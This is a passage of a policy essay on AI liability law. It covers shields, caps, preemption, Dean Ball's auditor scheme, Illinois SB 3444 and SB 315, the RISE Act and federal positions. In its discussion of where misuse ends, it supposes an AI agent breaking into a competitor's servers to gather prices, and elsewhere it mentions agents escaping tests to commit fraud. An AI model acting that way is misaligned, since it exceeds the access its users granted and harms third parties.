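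Expert estimates are far higher than that. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI causes an extinction-level event, and a tenth of respondents gave at least 25 per cent. Those figures cover AI in general, but if a single training run accounted for even a thousandth of the 5 per cent, its fee would be $4 trillion. No developer could pay that, so the fee would work as a ban, and a government that believed the estimate would do better to prohibit the run directly.

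## Liability shields and caps

Fees, compulsory insurance and near-miss damages would all make developers pay more than they do now, or pay sooner. Some legislators, scholars and developers want the law to protect developers instead, at least those that meet certain conditions. They have four main devices:

- **Immunity** bars a claim altogether, as Section 230 does for websites whose users post something harmful.
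- **A cap** lets victims sue but limits what they can collect, as the Price-Anderson Act does after a nuclear accident.
- **A safe harbour** protects a company that meets stated conditions, such as passing an outside audit. It may bar claims or only make them harder to win.
- **Preemption** means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can remove state tort claims this way without creating a federal claim to replace them.

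A single bill can combine several of these.

### How each device changes the developer's bill

The developer in the earlier example expects $6 million of damage a year from criminals, $3 million from stray agents and $1 million from plain faults. Suppose the criminal harm comes from a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $6 billion attack, the agents' harm comes from a 1-in-10 yearly chance of a $30 million accident, and the faults do $1 million of damage every year. The developer is rich enough to pay for any of these, and the table shows what it expects to pay each year.

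| Rule | Criminal users | Stray agents | Faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $6m | $3m | $1m | $10m |
| Immunity for harm of $1 billion or more | $0 | $3m | $1m | $4m |
| Cap of $500 million per accident | $0.5m | $3m | $1m | $4.5m |
| Safe harbour for misuse | $0 | $3m | $1m | $4m |
| Preemption of all tort claims | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Only the misuse safe harbour depends on the cause of the harm. But the cap and the immunity for large harms have almost the same effect here, because the criminal harm is rare and enormous. If stray agents were the source of the $6 billion risk, the cap and the immunity would remove most of the charge for agents instead.

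A misuse shield leaves the developer with a reason to prevent only the harm its systems cause without a criminal's help. The developer no longer saves any money by installing the $1.5 million filter that would stop $4 million of criminal harm, but it still saves $1.5 million by taking a $1 million precaution that halves the damage its agents cause.

Congress has passed a misuse shield before. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers over crimes others commit with their guns. Victims can still sue over a defective gun, or when a maker knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception against Remington, and its insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Outside such exceptions, the Act leaves gun makers with much more incentive to prevent defects than to keep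 guns away from people who would misuse them.

Some AI companies want similar treatment. In March 2025 Google told the White House that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

### Dean Ball's bargain

Dean Ball makes the fullest case for a misuse shield in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed auditors. He accepts that a developer should be liable if a model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, but he objects to making the developer pay for what its customers choose to do.

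Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A power company can be strictly liable when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but it isn't liable when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. He thinks intelligence is an even harder case, because liability usually depends on what a company could foresee, and people use intelligence for everything they do. In his thought experiment, humans are still basically apes when somebody finds a spring whose water makes people intelligent and starts selling it. If the seller were liable for everything its customers later did with their intelligence, nobody would sell the water for long.

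The comparison with power companies is weakest on control, because a power company can't tell what its customers use electricity for, whereas a developer's model reads each request and writes the answer. Negligence law also makes a company pay only for harm it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, not for all the harm it could foresee. Ball's objection is stronger against strict liability, which applies even when a company has taken reasonable care.

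He has more practical arguments too:

- **Open models.** A developer can always protect a closed model better than one whose weights it has published. A plaintiff could therefore always say that the developer should have kept the model closed, which Ball thinks would amount to strict liability for open models.
- **Deep pockets.** Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone hurt by a business that used Manus would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, even if it had little to do with the harm.
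- **Uncertainty.** Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, in whatever order the cases happened to arrive. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.
- **Cost.** Only about half of the money paid out in tort litigation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal vaccine injury programme.

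The argument about open models is overstated, because a court applying Learned Hand's test would count the loss of an open model's benefits as part of the cost of keeping it closed. The argument about uncertainty is better, because even a developer that would win every case has to spend money and time defending itself, and can't tell investors in advance what a court will require of it.

Under Ball's scheme, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that passed the audit would be fully protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

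The audits could replace some of the lost incentive. Without the scheme, the developer in the table would buy the $1.5 million filter and expect to pay for the remaining $2 million of criminal harm, so misuse would cost it $3.5 million a year. It would join if the auditors' demands cost less than that, so an auditor could demand the filter and further precautions. But nothing would reward the developer for a precaution that the auditor hadn't thought of.

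Developers would also look for a lenient auditor. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a lax auditor's licence, and every developer that relied on that auditor would lose its protection. Suppose a strict auditor's demands cost $3 million a year, a lenient one's cost $1 million, and losing protection for a year would add $2.5 million to the developer's costs. The developer would then choose the lenient auditor unless the yearly chance of revocation was above 80 per cent. The threat of revocation would be far stronger if it also let victims sue over harm already done.

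Ball also hopes that developers would share information more freely with a neutral private body than with a regulator who might use it against them. A shield for misuse would encourage this unevenly, because a developer could tell its auditor about criminals on its platform with little fear of lawsuits, while a report that its own agents had escaped could still end up in court.

The biggest difference from the nuclear bargain is that victims get no guaranteed fund. Under Ball's scheme, victims of a certified developer's model would give up their claim against the developer, and in return would have only the protection the audits had provided beforehand. If the $6 billion attack happened anyway, they could sue the attackers, who would probably have little money.

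### A cap in return for guaranteed payment

Victims can gain from a cap when it comes with compulsory insurance. Suppose a developer with $300 million causes $5 billion of damage. With a $2 billion cap and insurance for that amount, the victims collect $2 billion. Without the cap and the insurance, they collect $300 million. The same cap would leave victims worse off if the developer were worth $2 trillion, because it could have paid the whole $5 billion.

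A cap in a statute can also become far too low. When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, a 1990 law limited a company's liability for most economic and environmental damage from an oil spill to $75 million, unless the company had been grossly negligent or broken certain rules. BP waived the limit, which was about a thousandth of what the disaster eventually cost it. Legislators who set a dollar cap on liability for AI accidents today would be guessing, because AI changes much faster than oil drilling.

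### Where misuse ends

A liability shield for misuse would give developers a reason to blame as many accidents as possible on misuse. OpenAI has already made that argument about Adam Raine's death. If a statute didn't define misuse, a judge might have to dismiss a lawsuit like the one his parents filed before anyone examined how the chatbot behaved.

Agents that customers run would cause similar disputes. Suppose a business asks an agent to collect prices from a competitor's website, and the agent breaks into the competitor's servers to get them. The business didn't ask for a break-in, but it might have ignored the developer's instructions by giving the agent too much access. Ball expressly preserves claims over a developer's own use of its models, and his shield covers only misuse by others, so this case would depend on whether ignoring instructions counts as misuse.

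He would accept weaker versions of the shield. It might apply only below some limit, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above the limit, the law might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or it might offer no protection. With no protection above the limit, the developer in the table would again face the full $6 million charge for the $6 billion attack.

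California's SB 813 was close to Ball's design. An early version would have given developers certified by private bodies a defence against suits over injuries and property damage. Accounts conflict on whether the bill failed or the governor signed it in September 2026. If a version became law, developers would have a shield only if that defence survived the amendments.

### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill would have protected developers from the largest claims but not from smaller ones. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on 4 February 2026. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), it reached the Senate's committee on AI and social media two weeks later.

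The Illinois bill *SB3444* (2026) would free a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. The developer could meet the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

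The shield would apply to harm such as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The model ARCH Act makes developers strictly liable at about the same threshold. If a careless developer's model killed 99 people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the families could claim $990 million. If it killed one more person, the shield would leave them with no claim unless they proved recklessness. A developer sued over $950 million of property damage would have a reason to argue that the damage had reached $1 billion.

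The conditions added little for the largest companies, which California already requires to publish safety frameworks. Publishing a protocol is also easier than following it. A developer that ignored its own protocol might count as reckless, but victims would have to prove it was.

The shield treats misuse and loss of control alike, so it is closer to cause-neutral than Ball's, but it weakens the incentive to prevent both. Without the shield, the $2 trillion company in the earlier examples would buy the $300 million precaution, which saves it $500 million a year. Under SB 3444, the company would owe nothing unless it was reckless, so it would have to justify the precaution by the damage a catastrophe might do to its reputation and sales.

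OpenAI supported the bill. In a statement to CBS News, it emphasised transparency, consistent rules across states and penalties like those in California and New York, and did not mention the immunity. Anthropic opposed the bill as written, saying that good transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents.

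On 22 May the Illinois General Assembly sent SB 3444 back to the Senate's Assignments committee, where it stalled. Legislators instead passed SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law requires audits and incident reports and sets penalties of up to $3 million, which only the attorney general can pursue. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that a late amendment clarified that the bill creates no right for private citizens to sue.

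That amendment protects developers much less than a liability shield would. A family can't sue a developer merely for breaking SB 315, but it can still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that California's and New York's laws on frontier models also leave enforcement entirely to the attorney general.

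Even if SB 3444 had passed, it would have protected developers only where Illinois law applied. Courts often apply the law of the state where the injury happened, so people hurt in Ohio could probably have sued under Ohio law. A developer that wants a complete shield therefore needs Congress to pass one.

### Federal law that overrides state claims

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would create a narrow federal liability shield. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025), it would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools at work. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card (a summary of what the model can and can't do) and its key design specifications. The professional would remain responsible for checking the results, and a single federal standard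 would replace state rules.

The RISE Act's shield mostly covers faults, while Ball's covers crimes. Suppose a medical AI recommends the wrong dose for a rare condition, causing $20,000 of harm a year at each of 1,000 clinics, or $20 million in total. Checking every dose by hand would cost a clinic $30,000 a year, so no clinic does it. The developer could correct the fault for $1 million, but under the RISE Act it wouldn't have to pay for the harm. The clinics would pay for the correction if they knew about the fault, which is why the Act's disclosure condition matters. That condition works only if the developer has found and published the fault.

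A much broader proposal came the same month. The budget bill that the House had passed would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules, including liability rules, for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

Other federal bills would override state AI laws without mentioning lawsuits. Whether such a bill would also bar tort claims can depend on a single word. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a federal statute barred states from adding their own "requirements" for certain medical devices. The Supreme Court held that this ban covered tort suits, since a damages award in effect requires a company to change its product. In Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), the Court held that a statute overriding any state "law or regulation" on boat equipment did not stop a man from suing over the unguarded propeller that had killed his wife.

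Federal law can block tort claims even when the statute has a clause preserving them. The federal car safety statute in Geier v. American Honda (2000) had such a clause, but the Supreme Court still rejected a suit over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. An AI developer could make the same argument if a federal agency had deliberately let it choose among safeguards.

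Anthropic's draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That list doesn't include tort suits, but a family suing Anthropic for not commissioning more outside tests would be asking a jury to set a standard for outside evaluation. If the final text overrode state "requirements" on that subject, Anthropic could argue that the law barred the suit. This is an early draft that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress, so there is time to add a sentence settling whether such suits can go ahead.

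The FRONTIER Act's effect on tort claims is also unsettled because Representative Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only state AI laws that are less stringent than the federal one. A verdict against a developer that had passed every federal audit should survive under that wording, because it applies a stricter standard than federal law. Her Republican co-author, Representative Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

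Even without preemption, passing a federal audit would help a developer in court, because juries usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. Careful companies would get some of the certainty that Ball wants for them, and victims could still show that the rules were inadequate.

### What the Trump administration wants

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability shield for AI developers twice in September 2026. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, he told the House Financial Services Committee that the best way to guarantee safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate", and urged both houses not to consider a waiver. A week later he told CNBC that developers were warning of a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for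 a shield. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, quotes him calling that "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

Bessent seems to have combined two requests. FedScoop reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". That sounds like an antitrust waiver to let competitors discuss safety, which would not stop an injured person from suing. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill fits Bessent's description much better.

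Other officials have taken similar positions. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's new task force on AI, said of developers whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, cited existing product liability law as part of how to hold developers accountable, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

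However, most of that law belongs to the states, and the president has tried to stop states from making rules for AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that Illinois and other states were going ahead anyway six months after his warning. If Congress overrode state AI laws broadly enough to cover tort suits and created no federal claim, the result would be the exemption Bessent says he opposes.

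At a task force meeting on 12 November, officials also urged federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg. An administration spokesperson instead said the aim was to help providers of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). Either way, agencies can withhold their own penalties but can't stop a hacked company from suing.

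Congress could encourage developers to report incidents without excusing them from liability. After a plane crash, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause out of suits for damages, but victims can still prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI incident reports would keep a developer's report from being used against it in court. The developer would still have to pay for the harm if victims sued and won, so it would still have some reason to stay silent, because a report could alert victims who hadn't known whom to sue.

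### After the November elections

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January, so supporters of the AI LEAD Act, the Hawley–Murphy hacking bill and the RISE Act would have to start again.

The new Democratic majorities make a federal shield less likely, but they can't enact liability rules alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Hawley has sponsored liability bills, which suggests that a few Republicans would vote for one. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate than the Democrats have. A veto would be awkward for Trump because his Treasury secretary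 wants creators to be liable, though the White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws, as Florida's has done, and state legislatures can adopt a model bill such as the ARCH Act.

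Party control doesn't determine how a state will vote on liability. A Democrat sponsored the Illinois shield, and the Florida official suing OpenAI is a Republican. Companies that fail to get a shield from Congress could ask friendlier states for one, but it would protect them only where that state's law applied.

The FRONTIER Act may matter more to victims than any separate liability bill. It has Republican co-sponsors, and its audits, incident reports and emergency powers have support in both parties. If it passes without a clause preserving state tort claims, developers will have a new argument for having those claims dismissed.
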